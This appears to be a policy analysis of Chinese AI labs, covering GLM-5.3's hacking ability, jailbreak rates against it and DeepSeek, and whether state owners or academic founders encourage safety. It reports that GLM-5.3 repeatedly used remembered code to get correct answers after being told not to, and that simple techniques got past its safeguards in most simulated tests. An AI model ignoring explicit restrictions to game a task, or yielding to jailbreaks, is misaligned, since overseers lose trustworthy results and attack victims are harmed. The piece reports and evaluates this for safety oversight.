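GLM-5.3 is much better at hacking than GLM-5.2. Baptista and Chen reported that in Zhipu's tests it scored 84.5% at finding and confirming security flaws, slightly above the 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, but 54.4% at turning flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at producing working attacks, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

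Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's model, Claude, with its safeguards on. The researchers conclude that Zhipu released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse".

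Anthropic competes with Zhipu and gives only vetted organisations access to its strongest hacking model, so it gains if customers and governments come to see open models as dangerous. But other testers support the main finding. The security firm Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen attack scenarios based partly on real incidents. According to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026), the model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular isn't fully independent of the American labs either, since OpenAI and Anthropic have used its tests in their safety reports.

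Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 broke rules. The testers planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Its memory of the original code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs they examined. Even when they explicitly told it not to reproduce remembered code, it repeatedly did so and used that code to get the right answer. An agent that ignores restrictions in a test might also ignore them in a company's real systems.

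Open models also help defenders. Axios reported that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American models refused to help. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects during trials with Tsinghua, Nankai University and several security companies. The article calls these trials "red-teaming", which usually means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. In these trials the model looked for weaknesses in other software, so the count is evidence of its ability but not of its safeguards.

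The two-week delay gave defenders little time. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, closed models had reached GLM-5.3's level of hacking ability six to seven months earlier. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, nearly three weeks after the weights became public and too late to change the release.

### The labs compared

The table lists these findings alongside each lab's owners and founders. Shareholdings are the approximate totals from earlier sections, and the grades are from the AI Safety Index.

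| Lab | State ownership | Academic founder | Safety framework | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | About 15% after listing | Yes | None by June 2026 | D-; GLM-5.3 refused none of 13 attack scenarios |
| Alibaba | No leading state investor | No | None by June 2026 | D- |
| DeepSeek | None known when graded; nearly 5% since autumn 2026 | No | None by June 2026 | F; R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests under a jailbreak |
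| Moonshot AI | About 18%, held indirectly | No, but a recent doctorate | None known | No grade; Kimi K3 attempted attacks without being stopped |
| Naive AI | None known | Yes | None known | None found |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State institute | Not a company | Published July 2025 | No grade |

Only three Chinese companies have been graded, which is far too few for a statistical test. *Red Lines* (2026), an American national-security assessment, counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable models. Zhipu is the only graded Chinese company with large state shareholders and the only one with an academic founder. If it behaves differently from the others, we can't tell from the grades whether the cause is its owners, its founders or something else.

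### Do state owners impose caution?

State investors could have used the rights they held before Zhipu's listing to ask for a safety framework. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments before the cities began making large investments, and about half of their money had arrived by the time the company missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing a framework. The funds may have raised the subject privately, but their investment was not enough to get one published.

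The eight funds have a financial interest in avoiding long delays. They can't sell their Zhipu shares yet, so they would lose money if a delay let a competitor get ahead. City funds also answer to governments that want local companies and jobs.

DeepSeek can't yet be used to test this claim, because the index stopped collecting evidence in early June 2026, shortly before the company received its first outside investment, including money from the national AI fund. If DeepSeek's grade improves in the next index, state influence could be the reason, but so could preparations for a stock listing.

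Shanghai AI Laboratory is the best evidence that a state owner can be cautious, because it has produced the kind of safety framework that the companies lack. But the laboratory doesn't depend on selling a flagship model, so it would lose less by following its own thresholds. A government that creates an institute can also give it safety work from the start, which a fund that owns 2% of a listed company cannot do.

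### Do state priorities reward speed?

National policy rewards quick adoption through the AI Plus targets and the competition between cities for AI companies. The draft export controls exempt public technology, which could add an incentive to publish model weights. Publishing a dangerous model's weights might let a lab run it abroad without the licence it could need if it kept the model private.

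Zhipu released GLM-5.3 only 59 days after GLM-5.2. In June, its founder Tang Jie predicted that an open model would rival Anthropic's Fable before the end of the year, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

Competition alone could explain this speed. DeepSeek received its F before it had a known state shareholder. The Future of Life Institute found that in the United States, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models become too dangerous. Chinese policy probably adds to the pressure, but there is no documented case of a lab skipping a safety test to meet a state target.

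### Do academic founders bring safety research?

Zhipu has some safety expertise from universities. In 2023 it bought full control of a company from sellers including the Tsinghua professor Huang Minlie. That year, Huang's research group released SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English that test language models on subjects such as offensive language, bias, mental health, illegal activities and privacy. This is serious safety research, but it has more to do with the content rules than with the danger of a model that can break into a network.

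Founders bring the research they know to their companies, and Tang and Dai Jifeng came from data mining and computer vision rather than safety. Dai's four colleagues from Shanghai AI Laboratory were known for the lab's image-and-text models rather than its risk framework.

The grades give the claim little support. Zhipu scored well above DeepSeek but only 0.01 points above Alibaba, which has no academic founder. Zhipu may also have outscored DeepSeek because it answered the institute's survey and DeepSeek did not. Naive AI would be a more useful comparison because it has an academic founder and no known state shareholder, but no outside body has published a safety assessment of its first model.
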